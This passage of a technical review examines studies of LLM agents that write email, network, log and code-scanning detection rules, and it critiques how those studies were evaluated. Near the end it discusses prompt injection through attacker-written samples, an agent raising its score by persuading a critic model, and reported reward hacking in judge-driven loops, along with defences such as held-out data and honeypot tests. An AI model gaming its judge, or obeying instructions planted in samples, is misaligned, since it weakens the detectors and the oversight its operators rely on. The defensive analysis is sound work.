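4. It runs a draft on the original email and then on past mail, a search that Sublime calls a hunt.
5. Subagents, which are language models with narrower jobs, examine the matches. They report how many were malicious, how many were harmless and how easily an attacker could evade the rule.
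6. ADÉ revises the rule and hunts again until the results are acceptable, then passes it to a reviewer.

The hunt can expose false alarms and turn up other emails from the same campaign, which helps ADÉ write a rule that covers more than one message. But a draft that is too narrow returns few matches, and the hunt doesn't show what the draft missed.

### How Sublime scores a rule

Bertiger and colleagues use three measures. The main one is an accuracy score:

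$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{TP_{\text{unique}}}{TP+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is precision. In the second, $TP_{\text{unique}}$ counts only malicious emails that no other rule in Sublime's main collection catches. A rule that flags ten emails, eight of them malicious and six of those unique, scores 0.7. The score leaves out recall because nobody knows how many malicious emails went unnoticed.

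The second measure is brittleness, which estimates how easily an attacker could get around a rule:

$$B=\frac{100}{1+e^{k(R/P-x_0)}}$$

$R$ is the number of points a rule earns for robust conditions, such as how rarely a sender writes or whether a text roughly matches a pattern. $P$ is the number of penalty points for exact matches on things an attacker can easily replace, such as a domain or a file hash. The constants $k$ and $x_0$ set the shape of the curve, and a higher $B$ is worse. The formula uses only the text of the rule, so it does not test the rule against a modified attack.

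The third measure is cost, which Bertiger and colleagues calculate by multiplying pass@k by the cost per attempt. In research on code generation, pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes a set of tests. They use it to mean the number of attempts ADÉ needed before the validator accepted its syntax, so a "pass" means only that the rule parses.

### ADÉ against human-written rules

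To compare ADÉ's rules with human-written ones, Bertiger and colleagues removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base. An expert picked a representative email that the missing rule would have caught, and ADÉ wrote a rule from it. The researchers then ran the human-written rule and ADÉ's rule on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, and labelled the relevant emails by hand.

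| Target of the rule | Human: malicious / benign emails flagged | ADÉ: malicious / benign emails flagged | Human score | ADÉ score | ADÉ cost (attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback scam in a PDF | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 | 0.982 | 0.871 | $3.11 (2) |
| Script in an image inside an attached email | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 | 0.996 | 0.998 | $5.13 (3) |
| HTML smuggling | 14 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 0.813 | 0.625 | $3.48 (3) |
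| Business fraud with mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 | $2.07 (2) |
| Fake Coinbase message | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 | $2.54 (2) |
| Fake voicemail | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 | $2.55 (2) |
| Microsoft Dynamics form phishing | 57 / 0 | 56 / 0 | 0.711 | 0.714 | $1.51 (1) |
| Piano giveaway scam | 99 / 1 | 38 / 0 | 0.780 | 0.737 | $2.07 (2) |
| Fake photo share | 231 / 9 | 202 / 0 | 0.913 | 0.963 | $2.41 (2) |
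| Explicit Google Group invitation | 10 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | $1.65 (1) |
| Lookalike domain | 8 / 2 | 6 / 0 | 0.800 | 1.000 | $1.51 (1) |

Of the 11 pairs of rules, the human rule scored higher in five, ADÉ's scored higher in five, and one pair tied. The human rules caught far more malicious emails, 3,345 in total against 740 for ADÉ's, though these sums may count some emails under more than one rule. Overall precision was almost the same, at 98.1% for the human rules and 97.9% for ADÉ's. All 16 of ADÉ's false positives came from its Coinbase rule, which was also the only one to catch more malicious emails than its human counterpart.

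The score does not reflect this difference in how many malicious emails the rules catch. ADÉ's voicemail rule scored 0.917 and caught 6 malicious emails, while the human rule scored 0.826 and caught 304. ADÉ's Coinbase rule caught more than three times as many as the human rule but scored much lower. Telling an agent to maximise this score would encourage it to write narrow rules.

Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison somewhat "apples to oranges" because the human experts wanted to cover a broad behaviour and had a large collection of emails to work from, while ADÉ had to deal with one message. The results show that ADÉ can write a clean, narrow rule for a few dollars (the eleven cost $28.03 in total), but not how it compares with an engineer doing the same job. Giving an engineer the same email would have been a fairer test.

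Bertiger and colleagues print a pair of rules that shows how narrow ADÉ's rules can be. Both look for a script hidden in an image inside an attached email. The human-written rule opens the attached email, finds image files of the right type and searches them for any of about ten signs of a script. ADÉ's rule searches for fewer signs and also requires the recipient's address to appear in the attachment. The sample presumably met that requirement, but an attacker could leave the address out.

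Average brittleness was nearly equal, at 69.1 for ADÉ's rules and 68.8 for the human rules. This is weak evidence that the rules are equally hard to evade, because all but one of the 22 values fall between 66 and 73, so the measure barely distinguishes one rule from another. ADÉ also gets feedback on robustness while it writes, so its rules are evaluated with the same kind of measure that guided their writing.

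The test data probably favoured ADÉ as well. The experiment held out human rules but apparently no separate set of mail, so ADÉ may have revised its rules on the same messages that were later used to score them. Closely related rules also stayed in its knowledge base. For example, when ADÉ wrote the rule for scripts in images inside attached emails, where it came close to the human result, it could still consult a rule for scripts in images generally. Mail that people send to a security company also contains many more attacks than an ordinary inbox, which raises the precision of every rule, whether ADÉ or a person wrote it. Bertiger and colleagues reported no results for several of the rules they selected, including ones for QR codes and sextortion.

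### When a rule can act on its own

In the 2025 evaluation, a match usually led to further triage by a model or an analyst. According to Sublime Security's current documentation, *ADÉ*, a person approves each rule by default, but a customer can now let ADÉ activate any rule whose precision on past mail clears a threshold, preset to 99%. An activated rule against malicious mail quarantines every message it matches unless the customer changes that setting.

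Ten of the eleven rules in the evaluation would have passed the 99% precision threshold, including the voicemail rule, which had only six matches. The documentation warns that a small number of matches can inflate precision. At the usual 95% confidence level, six matches without an error are compatible with a true precision as low as 61%. Establishing 99% precision takes about 300 matches without an error, and none of ADÉ's error-free rules had more than 239. These calculations also assume that matches are independent, but emails from one campaign are often near copies of each other. It would be sensible to require a minimum number of matches in addition to the precision threshold.

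### Generating and repairing Suricata rules

A Suricata rule has to specify where in a connection a string must appear, and a rule with the right string in the wrong place never fires. *GRIDAI* checks for this error by running every draft rule. Its agents write or repair a rule only when no existing rule fires on a new web attack. The system accepts a repair only if the rule fires on both the new sample and the sample stored from the old attack. After repeated failures, it writes a new rule instead.

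In the main experiment, the agents worked from 75 samples of 43 attack types, recorded during a cyber defence exercise. The finished rules then ran on 216 other attack samples and more than 18,000 benign ones.

| Version of the system | Rules written | Attacks detected | Benign samples that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27 | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Without repair | 73 | 94.4% | 1.4% |
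| Without running drafts in Suricata | 43 | 72.2% | 0.1% |
| Without stored attack samples | 47 | 86.6% | 0.9% |

Repair kept the ruleset small, which cut duplicate alerts and eliminated roughly 250 false alarms, but it had almost no effect on detection. Fewer false and duplicate alerts are useful because the agents never see benign traffic while they work, so they have no direct way to notice a noisy rule.

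The 95.4% was measured on attacks that the agents had not seen, so it is better evidence than a score on the original samples. But these attacks were of the same types as the originals, and the experimenters had selected them by running Emerging Threats, a large public ruleset, on the recorded traffic. Human-written rules therefore already caught every test attack, and the language model, GPT-4.1, may well have seen some of those rules in training.

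### Letting a compiler write the rule

Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026), in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, keep the language model away from Suricata's syntax altogether. Their method starts from one web request that attacks a connected device:

1. The language model picks out the parameter (a named field in the request) that the attacker appears to be exploiting.
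2. It writes a specification, a short Python function meant to return true for the attack's value and false for harmless values taken from real traffic.
3. A verifier tests the analysis against a mock server, which the language model also wrote. The server must respond to the attack, and changing the parameter must change what the server does. The function must reject the harmless values, and the server's logs must show that it processed the parameter.
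4. If a test fails, the failure goes back to the language model as a counterexample, with a diagnosis. The model can try up to 13 times before the method gives up and produces no rule.
5. A compiler, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, builds the Suricata rule from the original request and the model's analysis.

This search method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Yamamoto and Katsurai tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 281 known vulnerabilities, three times each. The method detected 81.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0%. RuleXploit, which writes rules from exploit code, detected 72.7% with a false-positive rate of 5.3%, and *GRIDAI* detected 69.5% with a rate of 0.5%.

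Yamamoto and Katsurai measured each method's detection rate on the same attack traces from which the rules were generated. The 81.5% is the share of attacks for which the method produced a rule that works on the example it came from. For the other 18.5%, it produced no rule. The experiment included no variants, and because the compiler derives its matching conditions from the value in the observed attack, a modest change to that value might evade the rule. Yamamoto and Katsurai acknowledge this and recommend testing on several variants of each attack in future.

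The false-positive rates come from 281 benign communications. RuleXploit's 5.3% is about 15 false alerts, and the difference between 0% and 0.5% is one or two. Zero alerts in 281 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, which is far too high for a busy network. The real rate is probably far lower, since each rule applies to only one server path and one parameter, but this test is too small to confirm that.

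Removing the verification loop from the method reduced detection to 41.3%. When the language model wrote the Suricata rule itself, detection was 70.8%. The false-positive rate stayed at 0% in every version, so the verification can't be what kept it there. The verifier checks a Python function against benign values to confirm that the language model has found the right parameter, but that function never becomes part of the final rule.

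*GRIDAI* scored 69.5% here, well below the 95.4% in its own evaluation, though this test should be easier. The smaller language model is a likely reason. Many of its rules contained the wrong string or checked the wrong part of the request, so they never fired.

### What each check adds

*RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured the effect of the checks separately. The system starts with a recording of all the traffic from a malware run in a sandbox, most of which is harmless background activity. A filter removes known benign flows, and a language model writes rules from the rest. Suricata then loads each rule and tests it on the malware recording and a set of benign recordings. A rule that fails any of these three checks goes back for repair, up to three times.

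The experiment covered 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families. Its F1 score measures agreement with experts by comparing the flows that the generated rules flag with those that Emerging Threats rules flag in the same recording. A rule that detects the malware by some other valid sign gets a lower score.

| Checks in use | Rules that parse | Rules that fire on the malware | F1 | False alarms on benign recordings |
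|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 72.1% | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Parsing | 85.2% | 71.5% | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Parsing and firing | 85.2% | 80.9% | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Parsing, firing and silence | 85.3% | 81.1% | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Checking the syntax barely improved the rules. Most of the gain in F1 came from replaying the malware, but this also raised false alarms by about 40%, presumably because some repairs loosened a rule until it fired. Replaying benign traffic then cut false alarms to about a twentieth. An agent that stopped as soon as its rule caught the attack would leave the analysts with the noisiest rules in the table. (Repairing false alarms has its own cost, since it often adds another exclusion to the rule.)

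Rehman and colleagues also ran the rules from each recording on other samples of the same malware family. The generated rules had a recall of 0.57 and the expert rules 0.60, so both missed about two fifths of the relevant flows. F1 was 0.67 for the generated rules and 0.75 for the expert rules. The result is encouraging for the agents, though the expert rules have perfect precision by definition here. The samples weren't adapted to the rules, and Rehman and colleagues exclude attackers who study the system to evade it.

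The same study compared RuleAutoPilot's fixed sequence of checks with a more independent agent, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent Claude Code. With both systems running on Claude Opus 5, RuleAutoPilot got an F1 of 0.656 on 200 recordings and Claude Code got 0.623. RuleAutoPilot used about a fortieth of the tokens. Claude Code had higher recall (0.967 against 0.830), but its rules flagged 11 times as many flows as the expert rules did, while RuleAutoPilot's flagged 1.5 times as many. Both systems' rules went through the same check for false positives on benign recordings, but those recordings evidently did not contain the kind of background traffic that Claude Code's rules matched. Some of the extra alerts may be real detections that the experts missed, but it is unlikely that most are.

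Encryption makes the task harder. F1 was 0.614 on recordings with mostly readable traffic and 0.355 on mostly encrypted ones. On the encrypted recordings, rules had to rely heavily on the names of the servers that the malware contacted, which an attacker can easily change.

### Rules that parse and still fail

Sigma is a common format for log detection rules, and software can translate these rules into the query languages of different SIEMs. Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, trained small language models on public Sigma rules and compared them with general-purpose models on 188 rules that were not in the training data. They conclude that valid syntax is a weak proxy for quality. Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 7.6 out of 10 for syntax but 3.8 for detection logic and 1.1 for using fields that exist in the logs.

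One task was to detect the download program curl.exe reading local files. The original rule requires both the program's name and the text "file:///" in the command. A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-20b, kept only the text condition, so its rule would also fire on any other program that used such an address. The rule still got full marks for syntax and fields. Only a test on benign logs or a careful reader would have caught the mistake, because the broader rule also fires when the attack is replayed.

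Davaslioglu and Kompella did not run any of the rules on logs. They used gpt-oss-20b, one of the models being compared, to score the detection logic. It gave its own curl.exe rule 5 out of 10 overall, so it did not always score its own rules highly. The best of the specially trained models scored 8.17 overall and gpt-oss-20b came third with 7.88, a gap too small to mean much with this scoring method. The prompts also supplied the field names and some of the values to look for, which an engineer working from a threat report would have to find.

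*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses a second language model to grade each Sigma draft and return it with comments. This can catch a missing condition, but the second model can still pass a rule that fires on half the company's servers. *GenTI* (2026) describes a stricter process that runs each rule on malicious traffic, benign traffic and variants of the attack. Those variants are useful for revising the rule, but a final test would need variants that weren't used in revision.

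*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on more of an engineer's job. An agent gets published threat reports and logs that mix a simulated attack with ordinary activity. It must find the relevant report, explore the logs, and write a Sigma rule and a working query. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 65% for the quality of the detection and 35% for intermediate steps such as finding the right report and logs.

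The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 over 50 tasks. This score isn't a success rate, because it includes points for intermediate steps. The model earned 76% of those points but only 57% of the points for the detection itself. Average scores across all the models were 0.585 on Linux machines, 0.517 on Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines) and 0.282 on cloud attacks, which require combining evidence from several logs. The agents fell short even though they could query the logs that contained the attack and didn't have to catch a variant of it.

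Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* announcement later added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the top score to 0.685. Today's models would probably do better. Still, a team can't assume that a strong general model will write good rules for the team's own logs, and Microsoft recommends human review before deployment.

The studies differ a good deal in which checks they apply, and when:

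| Work | Parses | Fires on the known attack | Silent on benign data | Catches unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertiger and colleagues | During writing | During writing | During writing, on past mail | On other emails, possibly the same ones as during writing |
| *GRIDAI* | During writing | During writing | Only in the final test | In the final test, on the same attack types |
| Yamamoto and Katsurai | Compiler handles syntax | In the final test | In the final test, on 281 communications | Not tested |
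| Rehman and colleagues | During writing | During writing | During writing | In the final test, on the same malware families |
| Davaslioglu and Kompella | In the final test | A language model's opinion | A language model's opinion | Not tested |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | In the final test | In the final test | In the final test, on background activity | Not tested |

### How well people do

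People struggle with the same checks. In the workshops that Teuwen and colleagues ran, about a third of the rules that participants submitted did not parse. The 3,146 valid rules seldom fired on benign traffic, with an average precision between 0.88 and 0.96 in the three main exercises. Recall was weaker, averaging only 0.37 on an exercise about malicious downloads.

Published rules were no more reliable. A rule from Emerging Threats for those malicious downloads had a recall of 0.25, while two others, for a remote-access tool, reached 0.67. An agent that misses a third of variants may be doing as well as the rules a SOC already runs. These studies tested different attacks, though, so it is a coincidence that RuleAutoPilot's recall of 0.57 is close to the workshop participants' overall average of 0.59.

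Previous knowledge had no significant effect on the quality of participants' rules. A random half of the group was also taught the principles of good rule design, and their rules followed the principles slightly better but detected no more. Most edits were small, and participants rarely dropped a design for a different one. An agent can easily draft five different designs, but someone still has to choose among them, and the visible tests are little help. Teuwen and colleagues suggest that teams collect more test data, including reports of false alarms from rules already in use, and this data would help an agent at least as much as it would help people.

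### Attackers write part of the input

All these agents read material written by attackers, such as emails, web requests and files quoted in threat reports. This material can contain instructions aimed at the language model. An attacker can also mislead an agent without instructions, by building a sample around a conspicuous detail that the next attack will lack or that legitimate mail shares. Running the rule on benign traffic offers some protection against quarantining legitimate mail, but a rule that is too narrow can pass every check except the one for unseen variants. Teams should therefore assume that any sample may be designed to steer the agent, and let the agent only propose rules. They should keep the validator, the stored traffic and the activation threshold where the agent can't change them.

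## Revising code-scanning queries without labelled data

Agents that write email and network rules usually start from a known attack, so they can at least check that a rule fires. A team scanning its own source code may have no known vulnerability to test against, because nobody has marked which parts of the code are unsafe. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) presents SESAA, a system for this situation. One language model, the agent, writes and revises the queries that search the code. A second, the critic, judges what the queries find, and SESAA uses its verdicts in place of labels.

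The queries run on Joern, an open-source tool that turns source code into a searchable graph. A query can check, for example, whether text typed by a user can reach a database command. The finished queries run without a language model, and an engineer can read and edit them.

### The loop and its tickets

1. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, starts with no queries. It explores the code and writes some.
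2. Joern runs the queries over all the code. Each match is a finding, with a location and a type such as SQL injection.
3. The critic, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, reads the findings in context and marks each one as real or a false alarm. SESAA stores the verdict and reuses it in later rounds.
4. Each supposed false alarm becomes a false-positive ticket. The agent can tighten the query until the finding disappears, or contest the verdict by arguing that the vulnerability is real. The critic then reconsiders that one finding.
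5. The critic also reads part of the code itself. Where it sees a likely vulnerability that no query flagged, it opens a false-negative ticket. The agent can broaden a query, add a new one, or argue that the code is safe.
6. The agent commits its revised queries, and SESAA scores them and keeps the best set so far. The cycle repeats until the budget of messages runs out.

In one contest, the critic had accepted a login cookie made with Python's `random.randbytes(32)`, reasoning that 256 random bits were enough. The agent replied that this function uses a predictable generator, which makes it unsuitable for secrets. The critic agreed and reversed its verdict.

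### The fitness formula

SESAA ranks sets of queries by a fitness score:

$$F=\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\hat p\,\hat c}\,(1+a)\right)$$

Estimated precision, $\hat p$, is the share of findings that the critic classifies as real. SESAA computes it separately for each query and vulnerability type, then averages the results so that one query with thousands of findings can't dominate. Estimated coverage, $\hat c$, is the share of false-negative tickets that the agent has resolved. The bonus $a$ rises to 0.05 over the first ten findings, which stops a query set with almost no findings from ranking first when scores are close.

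The square root of the product of precision and coverage is their geometric mean, which penalises imbalance between the two. For a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

Neither estimate depends on whether the code is actually vulnerable. Removing a finding that the critic doubts raises $\hat p$ even if the critic is wrong. Coverage would fall only if the critic later opened a false-negative ticket for the same code, which is unlikely when it has just judged that code safe. The agent can also resolve a false-negative ticket by successfully contesting it, so it can apparently raise coverage by persuading the critic as well as by finding vulnerabilities.

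The prompts in the paper's appendix don't quite match this formula. They have the critic sample five to eight findings from each larger group, and they define coverage as the share of vulnerability types with at least one finding. Under that definition, a query could lose all but one of its SQL injection findings without reducing coverage.

### The XPath repair

XPath is a query language for XML documents. If a program pastes a user's input into an XPath query, the user can change what the query retrieves. SESAA's first code-scanning query for this flaw flagged every call to a function named `xpath` or `select` that user input could reach.

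The critic flagged some findings as doubtful. In some of these, the program escaped the input first, replacing characters such as quotation marks with harmless codes. In others, it passed the input as a named parameter, which XPath treats as data. The agent read these cases and added an exclusion for each pattern, with a comment explaining why the pattern was safe. Estimated precision rose, and SESAA kept the new version of the query.

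Melo and colleagues say that an engineer would make this kind of repair and that it separates safe code from unsafe code. But the exclusions they print can also match unsafe code. The first looks for an escape code in any string in the surrounding function, so a harmless escaped string could make the query miss an unsafe call a few lines away. The second looks for the text `name=` anywhere in the call, so the repaired query would miss an unsafe call such as `xpath("//user[name='" + user_input + "']")`. Neither mistake lowers the score on a benchmark that has no such case.

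### Results of the eight runs

Melo and colleagues tested SESAA on the OWASP Benchmark for Python, a set of artificial test files from a software security foundation. It has 1,230 cases in 14 categories; 452 cases are vulnerable and 778 are safe. Over eight runs, SESAA had a mean F1 of 0.742 (standard deviation 0.084), a mean precision of 0.780 and a mean recall of 0.734.

| Queries | Labels available while writing or tuning? | F1 |
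|---|---|---|
| SESAA, mean of 8 runs | No | 0.742 |
| SESAA without feedback from the critic, mean of 5 runs | No | 0.713 |
| CodeQL, tuned, best of 9 attempts | Yes | 0.70 |
| Joern queries written in one turn, best of 9 attempts | Yes | 0.69 |
| Bandit, community rules | No | 0.37 |
| CodeQL, community rules | No | 0.30 |
| Semgrep, community rules | No | 0.19 |

A language model used the labels to tune queries for CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool. Six of SESAA's eight runs beat the tuned queries, but the 95% confidence interval for SESAA's mean score runs from 0.671 to 0.812, which suggests that the two perform about equally. That is still impressive, because SESAA used no labels. Beating the community rules is less impressive, because flagging every file would score 0.54.

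The high share of vulnerable files also inflates SESAA's precision, which would fall to about 6% at the same error rates if only one file in a hundred were vulnerable.

### How much the critic contributes

Melo and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed, using five runs for each version. None of the three changes had a statistically significant effect on F1:

- With no feedback from the critic, precision fell to 0.642 but recall rose to 0.825 (p = 0.478 for F1).
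- With no false-positive tickets, every measure got worse (p = 0.091).
- With no false-negative tickets, the results varied more between runs, with little change in the average (p = 0.468).

Five runs can easily miss a real effect, and each run costs hundreds of dollars. A supplementary Bayesian analysis with a sceptical starting assumption gave a 93% probability that removing false-positive tickets does harm. So the tickets probably help, but most of SESAA's performance seems to come from the agent's existing knowledge of vulnerabilities. Even the first comparison didn't remove the critic entirely, because SESAA still used the critic's score to choose the final set of queries.

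### Ninety-seven real vulnerabilities

Across the eight runs, the critic's false-positive tickets covered 1,108 different findings, and the agent's repairs removed 665 of them. According to the withheld labels, 568 of the removed findings were false alarms and 97, about one in seven, were real vulnerabilities. The share of removed findings that were real vulnerabilities ranged from zero in the best run to 32% in the worst.

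That is about 12 vulnerabilities lost per run. An average run missed about 120 of the 452, so mistaken repairs could have caused up to a tenth of the misses. The share would be smaller if later edits restored some of the lost detections.

In every run on this benchmark, the agent's selective repairs gave a higher F1 than ignoring all the tickets or clearing all of them. But F1 gives false alarms and missed vulnerabilities the same weight, even though a false alarm may take up ten minutes of an engineer's time and a missed vulnerability can stay in the code for years.

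The critic was also too strict, underestimating the queries' precision in all eight runs, by 0.19 on average. Melo and colleagues describe this as erring on the safe side. That is true when someone is deciding whether to deploy the queries, but not when the critic's judgments become tickets, because each real vulnerability it misjudges leads to a request to stop detecting it. The agent can contest a ticket, but tightening the query is a surer way to resolve it because that doesn't require anyone's agreement.

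The critic's prompt may be part of the cause, because it defines a finding as real only if untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. That definition works for SQL injection but not for weak randomness, where the flaw exists without any input from an attacker. This may explain the critic's first verdict on the login cookie.

False-negative tickets were less accurate. Of 159, 61% pointed to a real miss, and the rest asked the agent to flag safe code.

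### Evolving and scoring on the same files

SESAA revised its queries on the same 1,230 files that Melo and colleagues then used to score them. Without labels, the agent couldn't fit its queries to the answers directly, but it could still fit them to patterns in the files, which share templates. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the Java version of the benchmark in which a program stores the user's input under "keyB" and harmless text under "keyA", then uses the harmless text. A query could treat anything read from "keyA" as safe, but that rule would be meaningless in any other program.

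The benchmark is public, so it may also have been in the models' training data. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't test the critic on disguised versions of the files. They also gave SESAA the benchmark's 14 categories as its targets. The 0.742 is therefore closer to a score on development data than to a held-out measurement, and nobody knows how much a held-out score would differ.

Two other studies suggest that it could be large. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) reviewed 500 false alarms from real Java projects and wrote exclusions for the patterns they found. The exclusions removed 81.8% of the reviewed false alarms, but only 15.8% of all the same queries' alerts across the full dataset. They also removed one of the eight known true positives. Many of the patterns were specific to a single project.

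*ZeroFalse* (2025) had language models judge code-scanning alerts using a basic prompt and an improved one. With DeepSeek-R1, the improved prompt lowered F1 on the synthetic OWASP benchmark from 0.895 to 0.791 but raised it on real code from 0.458 to 0.654. A developer choosing between the prompts by their benchmark scores would have picked the worse one for real code.

A team that evolves queries on its own code and then scans that code is in a better position, because the queries are partly meant to fit the team's coding habits. But they still have to catch vulnerabilities that programmers haven't written yet.

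Melo and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 12 open-source Python projects. The agent usually wrote queries for a version of the project from just before someone introduced a known vulnerability, and the researchers then checked whether the queries flagged the new code. The queries caught 10 of 19 vulnerabilities (95% confidence interval 32% to 73%). Queries written for the same project caught nine, and queries written for two other projects caught the tenth.

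The pilot is weak evidence for the revision loop, since the fitness signal had no effect in most runs. The catches show what the agent can do by reading and reasoning about code. Melo and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the queries raised, which matters because a query that flags every file operation would catch most path flaws. The vulnerabilities are public, so the agent's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

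### How exclusions accumulate in human-maintained rules

The XPath repair added two exclusions, which is also how people usually quieten a noisy detection rule. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) measured what happens to such exclusions over time, using version histories that Long and Evans had prepared from the public Sigma collection. The histories cover 8,234 changes to the logic of 2,355 rules over nine years.

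Their test counts three things before and after each change: the conditions that exclude events ($E_p$), the individual values in those conditions ($E_v$), and the conditions that select events ($S_p$). A change is a suppression if

$$\left(\Delta E_p>0\ \text{ or }\ (\Delta E_p=0\ \text{ and }\ \Delta E_v>0)\right)\ \text{ and }\ \Delta S_p\le 0$$

An edit counts as a suppression if it makes the rule ignore more than before and adds no selecting conditions to compensate. Counting values matters because a maintainer can add a program to an existing list of exceptions, which a comparison of rule structure alone would miss. Such edits made up 31% of all suppressions. One of them added a single path to a rule that detects programs reading the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, and the rule stopped raising alerts for that program.

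Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more and 37 with fewer. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years, using a method that accounts for exclusions too recent to have been followed that long. About half of the removals came within six months.

A long-lived exclusion isn't necessarily neglected, since an exception for a backup program should stay as long as the company uses that program. But maintainers don't seem to give closer attention to the exclusions that matter most. Exclusions on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique lasted about as long as exclusions on rules whose technique was also covered by others (p = 0.49), though the sample included only 71 exclusions on sole-coverage rules, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

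Many of the exclusions would also be easy to exploit. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the file-path exclusions by choosing a suitable file name or location. Another 33.0% name protected system folders, where the attacker would first need higher privileges.

One rule detects programs loading a library for Windows backup copies, which ransomware often deletes. It gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain. The other three disappeared only because someone rewrote them slightly. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded the whole "Program Files" folder and left a comment asking users to replace it with the exact applications they run. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

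Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this happens because people review a rule when it raises a bad alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that might lead someone to reconsider it. They offer this as an explanation that fits the data, and it seems right. Suppressed warnings in source code present a similar problem. Xiong and Zhang cite a finding that 50.8% of suppressions no longer silence anything but could hide a future vulnerability.

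To check the test, one author tried to label 120 changes by hand, but 22.5% were too ambiguous. The test's precision was 0.828 and its estimated recall was 0.911. The study covers a public collection, but a company may remove exclusions from its own copy. The study also can't show which exclusions are wrong, because that depends on the software a company runs.

An agent can add exclusions much faster than volunteers do. SESAA has false-negative tickets to counter excessive exclusions, which the Sigma collection lacks, but the experiments didn't show that the tickets work. A team could run the same kind of count on every revision an agent makes and give each exclusion an expiry date. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend first reviewing the broad, easily satisfied exclusions, which make up 12.3% of those that name a path.

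### How model judges fail

A judge can confirm a warning by finding one way to trigger the flaw, but to dismiss it correctly, the judge must rule out every way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested model judges on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5 making the decision, three set-ups dismissed between 11 and 18 of the real bugs. Instructing one coding agent to be cautious reduced the number it dismissed from 18 to 11.

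One of the real bugs shows how a judge goes wrong. The code checks that a number is no larger than 16 before using it as a limit. The number can still be negative, and a later conversion turns some negative values into large positive ones, so the check is less safe than it looks. An earlier language-model filter and a human review had both missed the bug.

False assurances can mislead models more than false alarms do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models code to audit along with notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. Falsely stating that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check reported missing and find it. In SESAA, an agent that contests a false-negative ticket is telling the critic that the code is safe,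 so those contests probably deserve more scrutiny than contests of false-positive tickets.

A model judge does more damage inside a revision loop, where its errors steer the next edit. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running such loops, in which one model rewrote prompts and another scored the results. The work was contract review, legal compliance and code quality, so it bears on security detection only by analogy. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, though the list has twelve, and sorts them into four classes:

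| Class | An example from Wahi | A similar risk when revising queries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory and crash; an expert gave it 1 | The critic accepts a safety check that doesn't work |
| Faulty scoring code | A prompt lost its grading instructions, the scoring code filled in a default grade of 3, and the broken prompt won | A query that fails on some files seems to have fewer false alarms |
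| Wrong labels | A data error marked a faulty contract as compliant, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules | A wrong verdict stays in storage, and the agent removes a correct detection |
| Reward hacking | Explanations full of the judge's favourite terms raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in accuracy | The agent learns which arguments win contests |

The deletion of the tax rules is the closest parallel to SESAA's 97 lost vulnerabilities. In both, the optimiser made changes that raised its score, and a wrong judgement about a single case permanently changed the detector.

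Wahi tried to improve one judge by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules did not help. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised exact agreement with the reference grades from 42.6% to 51.9%, or from 23 to 28 of 54 codebases. This is thin evidence, since the original prompt had matched 25 and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference grades. But the change only reorders what the prompt asks for, and SESAA's critic could use it, since its prompt asks for the number of real findings before the reason.

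### Checks that the judge can't overrule

Wahi's remedy is to let the judge advise and to give fixed checks the final say. The system has five layers:

1. Agents run in a sandbox where they can't reach the answers.
2. The models that diagnose problems and propose edits can't apply them, and they keep no memory between rounds.
3. Code rejects any edit that is too large, breaks the expected format or tells the model to use forbidden tools, even if the judge approves it.
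4. Where there are enough cases, some stay out of the loop in a fixed held-out set.
5. Each set of tests includes a case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejected or reversed changes. Six were edits that lowered the measured score after the reviewing model had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count slightly overstates what the automated checks caught, because it includes the prompt that lost its grading instructions, which only a human audit caught. For free-form work such as contract edits, a model judge produces the measured score, so the final check is less independent than it sounds.
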